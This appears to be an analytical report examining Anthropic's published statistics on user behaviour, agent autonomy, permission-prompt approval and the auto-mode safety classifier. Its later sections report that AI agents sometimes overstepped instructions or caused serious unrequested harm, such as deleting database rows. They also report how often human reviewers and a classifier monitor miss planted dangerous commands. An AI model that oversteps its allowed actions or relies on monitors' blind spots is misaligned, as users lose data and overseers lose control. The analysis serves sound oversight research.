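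In medical research, a related error is called immortal time bias. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, explain it through a study of whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. Researchers match each winner with a scientist who published similar work at the same time, and follow both from publication. Winners must have survived until they received the prize, so the time between publication and prize is called "immortal". The other scientists didn't have to survive that long to be included, so winners will appear to live longer even if the prize has no effect on health.

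The end of a conversation in a chat log corresponds to death in a survival study. A conversation enters the iteration group only if it lasts until the user iterates, so that group is guaranteed extra turns in which a check might occur. Some of those checks come before the iteration. If the tenant asks for a source in her second message and first requests a redraft in her sixth, the Index still counts the conversation as having both iteration and a check.

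### Counting per turn and in the right order

Analysts can reduce these biases by calculating rates per turn. If users have a 2% chance of checking at each turn, 1,000 conversations of three turns will contain about 60 checks, and 1,000 conversations of 15 turns about 300. Both groups have about two checks per 100 turns, so the rate removes the difference due to length. This method needs a label for every turn, but the classifiers in the Index labeled whole conversations.

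Analysts can also account for the order of events. In the Nobel example, they would count a scientist as a non-winner in the years before the prize and as a winner only afterward. In a chat log, they would count turns as "without iteration" until the user first iterates. The tenant's request for a source would then no longer count in favor of iteration.

Landmark analysis is another common remedy. The analyst chooses a fixed point, such as the third turn, groups conversations by whether the user has iterated by then, and counts only the checks that follow. Conversations that end earlier drop out, so the results don't cover people who check an answer immediately and leave. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* warns that a landmark that suits one study may not suit another. It also cites a review of studies based on a national cancer database, in which nearly 40% of the studies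 at risk of the bias did not adjust for it.

None of these methods makes the two groups alike. Yang and colleagues argue that the basic problem is that people who survive until the prize differ from those who don't, rather than that time is counted incorrectly. Suppose the tenant suspects that the notice period is wrong. She rephrases her question in her third message, which counts as iteration, and challenges the answer in her fourth. An analyst who counts per turn and respects the order of events will find iteration followed by a challenge, but the log won't show that her suspicion caused both.

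Biswas and Lin came closer to separating some of these explanations. In the public transcripts they studied, users who had just checked or challenged an answer seemed more likely to do so again at the next turn. This tendency was much weaker once the researchers separated differences between conversations from the order of the turns. Checking and challenging were concentrated in certain conversations, probably in large part because of the people or tasks involved. Differences between conversations can therefore look like one turn's effect on the next. The study doesn't directly test whether iteration leads to checking, since it examined whether one check leads to another.

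### Why checking is less common with artifacts

Users checked facts in 5.5% of the 1,209 conversations with artifacts and 9.2% of the 8,621 without, a gap of 3.7 percentage points. In conversations with artifacts, users were also less likely to identify missing context, by 5.2 points, and to question Claude's reasoning, by 3.1 points. The fact-checking gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 1.4 points in either direction.

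Iteration, however, was more common in conversations with artifacts. If iterating strongly prompted checking, or if extra turns were the main reason for checking, then checking should have been more common in those conversations too. Much of the iteration may have been requests such as changing a color, which don't involve judging whether anything is correct. The conversations with artifacts may also have been longer, in which case the gap in checking per turn would be larger than the published gap.

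Anthropic offers three possible explanations. A polished artifact may seem so complete that users see no need to question it. Artifacts may be more common in tasks where accuracy matters less than appearance or function. Or users may check artifacts off the platform.

Differences between tasks could produce the whole gap in fact-checking. Suppose users check facts in 5% of design tasks, such as laying out a poster, and in 20% of factual tasks, such as summarizing a law, whether or not Claude makes an artifact. If design tasks account for 80% of conversations with artifacts and 55% of the others, the rates of checking will be:

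with artifacts: 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 20% = 8%

without artifacts: 0.55 × 5% + 0.45 × 20% = 11.75%

In this invented example, the gap is 3.75 points, almost the same as Anthropic's, although artifacts have no effect on anyone's behavior. With the real data, Anthropic could compare conversations with and without artifacts for the same kind of task, but the Index doesn't report this comparison.

Experiments offer little help in estimating how much the task affects checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people respond to false information from AI systems and found no study that varied the category of content. A study that uses only medical questions, for example, cannot show whether people check medical answers more than other kinds.

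The labels may also fit artifacts poorly. A user who tells Claude that a button doesn't work has evaluated the app and found a fault. But this doesn't clearly count as checking a fact, questioning Claude's reasoning or identifying missing context.

Off-platform checking is plausible because people in Anthropic's later interviews said they usually tested code by running it. But people also check ordinary answers elsewhere, so unseen checks would close the gap only if they were 3.7 percentage points more common for artifacts than for other answers, counting only conversations where the user didn't also check in the chat. Neither the interviews nor the logs show how large this difference is.

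Interviews also give some support to the idea that polish makes users less careful. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of data visualization made charts with ChatGPT. Several trusted the charts because they looked clear, and missed design flaws in them. One person, whose charts averaged 2.4 design flaws each, praised them as easy to understand and reported high trust. Participants rarely checked the output, but the study had no comparison group that saw rougher-looking charts, so it can't show that the clear appearance was the reason.

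A polished look might also redirect users' attention without reducing it. *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (2026) cites design research in which prototypes that looked finished too early drew attention to minor issues. That would fit Anthropic's data, in which users kept refining artifacts but questioned their substance less often.

### Experiments on tone and appearance

Researchers can test whether polish reduces checking by showing randomly chosen people the same content in different forms. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, did this for confident wording. Each of 800 participants read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgment about an image and a short text. Some explanations contained planted errors. The researchers varied the tone by changing a few words, using terms such as "might" and "perhaps" in some explanations and "definitely" and "clear" in others.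 They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their trust in the system and their agreement with its judgment hardly changed.

These averages seem to include explanations without errors, where any reported error is a false alarm. Across all tones, participants reported errors in 15.5% of the error-free explanations and in 39.4% to 69.0% of the flawed ones, depending on the type of error. Fewer false alarms could therefore account for some of the 6.5-point drop from neutral to confident wording. But if a quarter of the explanations had no errors, reducing false alarms from 15.5% to zero would lower the average by only about four points, so confident wording probably also led people to miss some real errors.

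Park and colleagues asked every participant to judge whether there was an error. In ordinary use, people first have to decide whether to look for one. Yazan and colleagues measured that decision more directly by recording which pages people opened. Their participants saw either neutral answers or the same answers in a warm style, with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" Half the answers were wrong.

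The warm style had no statistically significant effect on whether people opened other sources or asked the chatbot further questions, but these estimates were imprecise, so the effect could still have been sizable. The warm style did make people more likely to agree with wrong answers, roughly doubling the odds in the researchers' model. Warmth also differs from the finished look of a document or an app.

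Biswas and Lin's logs show a pattern similar to Park's. Users were generally more likely to check and to challenge an answer when it contained uncertain language. But a model may express uncertainty when a question is difficult or its answer is weak, and users may be responding to the difficulty or weakness rather than the wording. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the tone at random.

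Some experiments that change an AI's tone also change the information people receive. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to only the turns where the AI was wrong, so people could tell from the hedges which turns to doubt. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns didn't change significantly. When the researchers instead placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedged turns were correct, and none of the differences in acceptance were statistically significant. The drop in acceptance of wrong turns therefore seems to have come largely from the accuracy of the warnings.

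*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying an AI's uncertainty. With one display, people were less likely to click on source links than with no uncertainty display, and they reported relying on the AI more. One participant said there was no need to check because the tool had summarized all the key information. This suggests that seemingly complete output can discourage checking, but the display also gave people extra information, so the study did not isolate the effect of seeming complete.

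Greater credibility doesn't necessarily mean less checking. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that readers considered scientific texts more credible after AI models had repeatedly passed them on to one another, whether the original texts were cautious or assertive. Readers' intentions to act didn't change to match, and the researchers measured perceptions rather than checking.

Better presentation can also help people find errors. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) asked business users to assess data analyses written by an AI. When the responses were clearly formatted, eight of nine participants noticed that the AI had tested only one price instead of a range, compared with five of ten in a preliminary study without this formatting. All the groups were tiny, and the formatting made a large difference for only this one fairly obvious flaw. When the formatted response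 also listed alternative methods, only four of nine people noticed the flaw.

A pleasant tone doesn't always make people less careful. The review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* describes an experiment by Pak and colleagues in which people were slightly better at detecting false statements from a polite chatbot than from a neutral one.

Only six of the 18 studies in the table by Blanchard and colleagues examined checking, whereas nearly all measured whether people relied on the AI's answer. A direct test of Anthropic's first explanation would randomly give people the same content as a finished artifact or as plain text, and record their checks both in the chat and elsewhere. None of the experiments described here did this. Confident wording can probably make errors harder to notice, but it is unknown how much of the artifact gap, if any, is due to polish.

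### Anthropic's advice to users

The Index advises users to keep refining the first response, question output that looks polished, and tell Claude how to behave in the conversation. All three may be good advice, but the data provide little support for them.

The advice to iterate assumes that iterating makes people evaluate answers more carefully. If stakes or noticed errors explain the correlation, asking people to send more messages may not make them check much more carefully. If length explains it, more messages may produce more checks, but they also produce more answers to check. If users have a 2% chance of checking the answer at each turn, they check 2% of answers on average, however long the conversation is.

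Anthropic repeats the advice in *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*, which is for teams and teachers. The guide acknowledges that the data can't prove causation and asks readers whether complex tasks might explain the correlation. But it still uses the headings "The iteration effect" and "The artifact effect", and suggests an exercise in which participants must send at least three follow-up messages. The Index lists, as a question for future research, whether encouraging iteration leads to more critical evaluation.

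The advice to question polished output is sensible whatever explains the artifact gap, because finished-looking work can contain errors. But the gap doesn't show that users leave artifacts unchecked, since they may be testing them elsewhere. The Index also didn't measure whether Claude's output was correct, so it can't show whether less checking led users to miss more errors. Some news coverage left out this uncertainty, including a headline in The Decoder, a technology news site, which stated that polished AI output "makes users less likely to check for errors".

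Anthropic's third piece of advice is to give Claude instructions such as "Push back if my assumptions are wrong". The Index reports that users told Claude how to interact with them in 30% of conversations, but not whether people who gave such instructions found more errors.

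## Do people oversee agents differently as they gain experience?

The AI Fluency Index compares conversations, while Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, also from February 2026, compares Claude Code users by how much they have used the product. Experienced users more often let the agent act without approval, but they also interrupted it more often. Anthropic concluded that people change how they supervise an agent as they get to know it, but the figures could look much the same if nobody changed.

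### Auto-approval and interruptions

Anthropic measured experience by number of sessions and included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

In Anthropic's interpretation, new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this because it suggests that people who auto-approve are still watching.

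### Who reaches 750 sessions

Only people who keep using an agent can become experienced users of it. Suppose 1,000 people start. Of these, 300 auto-approve half their sessions and 700 auto-approve 8%, so the average for new users is:

0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 8% = 20.6%, or about 21%

By the 750th session, 240 of the first group and 56 of the second remain. The average is now:

(240 × 50% + 56 × 8%) / 296 = 42%

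Auto-approval seems to have doubled, though nobody changed their habits. This is survivorship bias, a form of selection bias.

The example matches Anthropic's figures only because it assumes that hands-off users are ten times as likely to stay as the others. If 60% of hands-off users and 30% of the others stayed, the average would rise to only 27%. Survivorship could easily explain part of the increase, but it could explain all of it only if the difference in retention were extreme.

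Reaching 750 sessions took unusually heavy use, however. The oldest accounts in the sample were about 152 days old when Anthropic published, so even their owners must have averaged nearly five sessions a day to get to 750. People who use an agent this heavily may have been unusual from the start. Causation may also have run in reverse, with auto-approve raising the session count, since someone who doesn't have to answer prompts can run several sessions at once.

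Oversight habits seem to differ greatly between people. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that the autonomy developers reported giving their agents varied much more between people than between kinds of work. They also cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, in which more risk-tolerant people were willing to accept more autonomy. If such people also keep using agents for longer, average auto-approval will rise with tenure.

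Early and late joiners may differ too. Someone who signed up on January 1 would have needed more than 15 sessions a day to reach 750 by publication, so nearly all the most experienced users must have joined in 2025. The new users could have joined in any month, including the weeks after mid-January when Claude Code's user base was doubling. Early adopters may be more skilled, and a study of Cursor users found that experienced developers accept agent-written code more often.

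In open-source projects, how people oversee agents can depend on their role. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) analyzed 6,819 accepted pull requests written by agents and found that a project's core developers reviewed the work more deeply, while peripheral contributors tended to merge it even when checking was incomplete. These groups differ by role rather than joining date. But if an agent's later users include more people of one kind, a comparison by tenure will partly reflect differences between kinds of people.

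### Why experienced users might interrupt more

A user who approves each action can object by rejecting a prompt. On auto-approve, the user has to interrupt, and has more time to do so because the agent runs longer without stopping. The overall interruption rate could therefore rise just because more turns are auto-approved, even if users' tendency to interrupt in each mode never changes. For example, if users interrupted 1% of manually approved turns and 21% of auto-approved ones, the overall rate would rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approved turns grew from 20% to 40% of the total. Such a wide gap seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain some of the rise. Anthropic's post doesn't give separate rates for the two modes, which would help show how much.

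Users could also interrupt more and still intervene less overall. Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. At that rate, a user who sees five prompts in a turn would reject at least one in 14% of turns (1 − 0.97⁵), if each decision is independent. If that user switched to auto-approval and interrupted 9% of turns, they would stop the agent less often than before. This assumes that the log counts rejections separately from interruptions.

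Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may bring harder tasks, and in its data people interrupt more often as tasks become more complex. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, also found that Claude did more work per instruction for people with greater expertise in the subject. If people with more subject expertise also tend to have used the agent longer, then experienced users are giving it more to do in each turn, and more can go wrong.

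Baumann and colleagues found that developers interrupted more often when they asked an agent to write code than when they asked it to explain or test code. A user who begins by asking questions about a program and later has the agent build features could therefore interrupt more without becoming more watchful.

Interruptions are also a rough measure of oversight. Claude labeled the reasons for 500,000 of them. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7%, the user wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic's post doesn't report whether these reasons change as users gain experience, so it's unclear whether the extra interruptions by experienced users are corrections.

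Some interruptions are responses to a request from the agent rather than signs that someone was monitoring it. In Baumann and colleagues' data, presenting a finished plan made up 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last step in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study by a company that sells data on software teams' work, used Claude Code records that didn't distinguish a person interrupting a run from one giving the agent more context.

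### The default setting

When Anthropic did its study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. Auto-approval could therefore rise with experience simply because people discovered they could turn it on. Anthropic acknowledges this, and says part of the trend may reflect users adjusting the product to suit their preferences for greater independence.

Some of these choices also last. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text instructions to the operating system). Someone who saves such a permission may see fewer prompts in every later session without making another decision about oversight.

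Classifier review is now the default on several plans, so new users on those plans no longer start by approving each action themselves. The February figures are therefore a poor guide to how these users' oversight will change with experience.

### Better models and longer turns

Models improved while these users were gaining experience, so people may have auto-approved more because the agent made fewer mistakes. By itself, that wouldn't explain the increase in interruptions, since better models should need less correction.

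Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may have applied the same standards as before and intervened less because Claude made fewer mistakes, though Anthropic presents the change as staff granting more autonomy and getting better results.

The measure is also per session, whereas the interruption rate for Claude Code users in general is per turn. If people interrupt 9% of turns, sessions of 60 turns will average 5.4 interruptions and sessions of 37 turns will average 3.3. Shorter sessions could therefore produce the same fall with no change in how people respond to each turn.

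Anthropic also found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds in the months before publication. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models are not the only cause, and suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements may also have contributed.

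Jellyfish Research saw a less steady pattern in spring 2026. The 99.9th percentile in its data stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. For the newer Opus 4.7, it climbed above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. People may take weeks to find out what a new model can do, so a smooth trend doesn't rule out the model as the cause.

A long turn also doesn't show whether anyone was watching. Jellyfish Research found that one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. The extreme percentile of turn length also depends on who is using the product. Anthropic's figure fell somewhat after mid-January, and the company suggests this may be because the user base grew and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

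In independent Claude Code data from January to September 2026, Baumann and colleagues found that the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes and that users interrupted about 4.5% of turns. Across all the agents they studied, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Interruptions stayed roughly stable in this population despite the increase in delegation. That doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, because they tracked the whole group over time and didn't compare users by tenure. New users could have kept the average down.

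### Experience, joining date and calendar time

How people supervise an agent could depend on how long they have used it, when they joined, and the date of the session, which determines the available models and features. Any two of these fix the third. For example, a person who joined in October and has used the agent for three months is using it in January.

Suppose the auto-approve rate rises by *a* points for each month of use, *b* points for each month later that a person joined, and *d* points for each month on the calendar. For someone who joined in month *c* and has used the agent for *t* months, the date is *c* + *t*. Leaving out a constant, the rate is:

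*a* × *t* + *b* × *c* + *d* × (*c* + *t*) = (*a* + *d*) × *t* + (*b* + *d*) × *c*

The data can reveal the sums *a* + *d* and *b* + *d*, but not the three separate effects, however large the sample. If *a* + *d* is four points a month, all four could come from experience, all four from better models, or two from each.

An abrupt change is easier to identify. If every group of users auto-approves more on the day a new model appears, experience is an unlikely cause. Separating gradual trends requires an extra assumption, such as that joining date has no effect. Counting tenure in sessions instead of months makes the relationship inexact, because people use the agent at different rates, but the most experienced users are then also the heaviest users, which creates the same problem as with the 750-session group.

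Following the same people over time would remove fixed differences between them, including their joining dates. In the survival example, it would show that nobody had changed. It still couldn't separate *a* from *d*, because a person gains experience as the calendar advances. Their tasks could also change over that time. People would drop out of the data when they quit, possibly because hands-off use had gone badly for them. An account's history also leaves out any experience its owner gained with another company's agent.

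### Studies that follow the same people

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, came closest to testing whether people oversee agents differently as they gain experience. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects, with 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. Between each person's early and late reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Overall, 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. Because both periods include the same people, the change can't come from strict reviewers leaving while hands-off ones stayed.

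Reviewers also made fewer comments on specific lines of code as they gained experience. When Yu and colleagues ordered the reviews by experience, the average fell from 1.01 comments per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Comments tended to fall most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. Yu and colleagues think this fits habituation, in which people inspect less after repeated good experiences, better than it fits justified trust. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and the study did not measure code quality directly.

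Yu and colleagues tried to separate experience from calendar time by including both in a statistical model for each reviewer. Approval tended to rise with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for 46%. Experience and date both increase with every review, so their effects can be separated only by comparing busy and quiet periods. If people review more when agents are submitting easy changes, the apparent effect of experience could be due to easier work.

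Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers probably weren't becoming more lenient in general. Habituation to agents would produce this pattern, but so would improvement in the agents. The study also leaves out people who gave up after reviewing a few bad pull requests. In addition, reviewing finished code differs from supervising an agent while it works.

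In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed the same 95 engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, asking whether they spent more or less time on six tasks when using AI. The answers shifted modestly towards reviewing, testing and debugging, though no single task changed significantly. This suggests that the engineers didn't stop checking as they gained experience, but the survey relied on their impressions of how they spent their time.

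Of the 158 eligible engineers in Vella and Blincoe's first survey, 60% completed both surveys. They didn't differ significantly from those who dropped out in gender, professional experience, role, programming language, company size or country, but engineers who check a great deal could still have been more or less likely to return. The engineers' tools also changed, with 82% using a different combination by the second survey.

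*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two years of activity by 800 developers and found that AI users wrote and deleted more code. None of these studies followed the same people's auto-approvals and interruptions over time. Anthropic can link a user's sessions, so it could repeat its February analysis using only people who reached 750 sessions and compare their first sessions with their last. Baumann and colleagues' public data could support a smaller version, since 78% of their 589 users contributed more than one session.

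### Should rules require approval of every action?

The logs support Anthropic's claim that requiring approval of every action would create friction. More than 40% of the heaviest users' sessions ran without manual approval, and such a requirement would force those users to work differently, whatever explains the trend.

The February data don't support its other claim, that the rule might not improve safety. Anthropic didn't compare the errors users caught, or the harm done, with and without manual approval. Experienced users could be giving up a precaution that works. If some people auto-approved, lost important files and stopped using the product, they would be missing from the experienced group.

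Better evidence on safety came in August, when Anthropic reported that paid testers who approved actions manually stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. This supports the claim that requiring approval may provide little protection. But the experiment compared manual approval with a classifier, so it doesn't show that experienced users who monitor the agent and interrupt it, as Anthropic described in February, would catch more.

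Wu and colleagues' survey also gives mixed support. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, so a required approval may not get much attention. But developers who gave their agents more autonomy were also more likely to approve actions without close review, which could mean they pay less attention overall rather than having moved from approving to monitoring.

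Anthropic also argues that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. This is plausible even without log data, but it applies mainly to rules that require approval for every action. A rule could instead require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review Claude's actions when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run live services.

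The advice may also apply less well outside programming. Anthropic points out that people can test and compare software before releasing it, whereas in some other fields, checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. How programmers supervise Claude Code is therefore weak evidence about whether a doctor or lawyer should have to approve an agent's actions.

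## Do approval rates show whether people catch dangerous or faulty work?

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that people who use Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a task. The company took the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. It also acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful user would approve too. The approval rate therefore does not show whether people stop the few dangerous commands.

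### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose Ana and Ben each see the same 1,000 permission prompts, five of which are for dangerous actions. Ana rejects the five dangerous ones and 25 harmless ones. Ben rejects 30 harmless ones and approves all five dangerous ones.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions rejected | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harmless actions rejected | 25 of 995 | 30 of 995 |
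| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Hit rate | 100% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.5% | 3.0% |

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of dangerous actions they reject, and their false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions they reject. Both terms are from signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal among similar-looking cases. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies the theory to airport security officers, who decide whether a bag might contain a prohibited item.

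The approval rate depends on the share of prompts that are dangerous, how often people reject dangerous actions (sensitivity), and how often they approve harmless ones (specificity). If only 0.5% of prompts are dangerous, catching every dangerous action instead of none lowers the approval rate by only half a percentage point. The rest depends on how people respond to harmless prompts. Rejecting one counts as a false alarm, but some of these rejections are good decisions, because a harmless command can still be the wrong next step.

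A reviewer can raise the hit rate just by rejecting more, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate don't mean much without each other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives both for the classifier that can review actions in place of the user. A fast first filter missed 6.6% of a set of real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A second stage, which re-examines whatever the filter flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of missed actions to 17%.

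That set of real actions contained only 52 cases, taken from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It leaves out actions that nobody noticed, so it can't show how often people catch dangerous or faulty ones.

Approval rates also depend on which prompts users still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. A developer who writes a rule for routine commands will see fewer harmless prompts, so their approval rate may fall even though they are reviewing less. Logged approvals may also come from agents rather than people, as happened at Bashi AI.

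In March Anthropic had put the approval rate at 93%. It doesn't say why the rate rose to 97%. People could have become less careful, Claude could have been proposing fewer bad commands, or the mix of users who still saw prompts could have changed.

Users rejected 39% of plans, so they don't accept everything Claude proposes. This doesn't show that they read plans more carefully than prompts, because plans may contain more to object to. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Users can see misunderstandings and bad approaches in a plan, but often not in a single command. They may also reject a plan just to ask for a small change.

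### Why developers click approve

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the detailed questions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default.

Habit was one reason for approving quickly. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. Other interviewees blamed deadlines, or said that stopping to click every few seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. Dissanayake and colleagues heard similar accounts in interviews with 12 regular AI users, including one who checked the AI's work closely at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good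 job.

Quick approval can also be reasonable. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, where a mistake does less damage. Some interviewees relied on backups and version control to undo errors. Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit rather than a mistake, because the action may be familiar or low-risk.

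If people save their attention for risky requests, they could catch a large share of the bad ones even though they approve nearly everything. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Wu and colleagues also found that developers were somewhat selective. The share who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. But 64% often approved at least one of the seven types of action in the survey without close review.

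Knowing about dangers did not seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often developers used agents and how long they had used them. People who work with agents in riskier settings may both hear about more problems and face more prompts, so awareness itself may have had no effect.

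These answers are people's impressions of their own behavior, and they vary with the question. Fewer than half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they read requests carefully, but 70.1% said elsewhere in the survey that they pay close attention to permissions. Neither survey could test whether people who reported reading carefully caught more dangerous actions.

### Harm in flagged sessions

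From May to June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in real Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at the level of deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode, in which the classifier reviews the agent's actions.

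Different false alarm rates in the two modes could produce this whole gap. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 1% of them harmful, and the pipeline flagged every harmful one. Suppose it also flagged 15% of the harmless sessions with manual approval and 41% of the harmless sessions in auto mode.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions, all flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 9,900 | 9,900 |
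| Harmless sessions flagged | 1,485 | 4,059 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The result matches Anthropic's figures exactly, even though both modes are equally safe in this example. The flagging rates of 15% and 41% are invented for illustration, and the real ones may be much closer together. They could also differ in the opposite direction, in which case Anthropic's comparison would understate the benefit of auto mode. One reason to expect a difference is that auto mode lets Claude work longer without stopping, which gives the pipeline more actions that might look suspicious.

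Anthropic adds that the gap held at every level of severity it tested. That doesn't rule out the explanation in the table, because if the pipeline flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share shrinks at every level.

Users also chose which mode to work in, and they may have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work. When Anthropic described the classifier in March, it warned that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Developers who took this advice would have approved actions manually when working on production systems, where serious harm is most likely. Manual approval could then look more dangerous even if it prevented more harm. The accounts had also all opted in to data use, so they may not be typical.

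A fairer comparison would cover similar tasks and report harm as a share of all sessions in each mode. Anthropic could estimate that share by grading a random sample of unflagged sessions along with the flagged ones. The post also doesn't give the number of flagged sessions, so readers can't judge how much of the gap might be due to chance.

### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Researchers who plant errors don't have to find out which actions were dangerous, because they know in advance. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved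 it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had rejected.

By these counts, the testers would also have added little as a second line of defense. They rejected only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out on a blog that the classifier still let 11% of the harmful actions through.

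Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, rejecting about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the interviews in which people described growing tired of prompts. However, Anthropic doesn't say how the timing of each dangerous command was chosen. If it wasn't random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

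With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether developers behave the same way in their own projects. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Most of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they were more willing to approve actions in such an environment. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

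The test may also have favored the classifier through the choice of planted commands. The classifier is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so it had an advantage if most of the commands were of these kinds. A developer might do better than the classifier on a command that looks ordinary but is wrong for the project, because spotting the problem requires knowing the project. In March, Anthropic reported that when the classifier missed a real case, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented.

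The published results also leave out false-alarm rates, the share of ordinary commands that the testers and the classifier each rejected. The comparison is incomplete without them, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands. The 0.4% false-alarm rate reported in March suggests that the classifier doesn't get its high hit rate by blocking everything, though that figure came from Anthropic employees' own sessions and an earlier version of the system.

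Anthropic designed the classifier, commissioned the study and used the results to support making auto mode the default. It also has a commercial interest in sessions running longer without stopping. Independent researchers could check the findings if Anthropic published the planted commands and each tester's results. The experiment is still much better evidence of whether people catch dangerous commands than the 97% approval rate. It casts doubt on whether ordinary approval prompts give reliable protection, especially late in a long session.

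### A higher hit rate in everyday tasks

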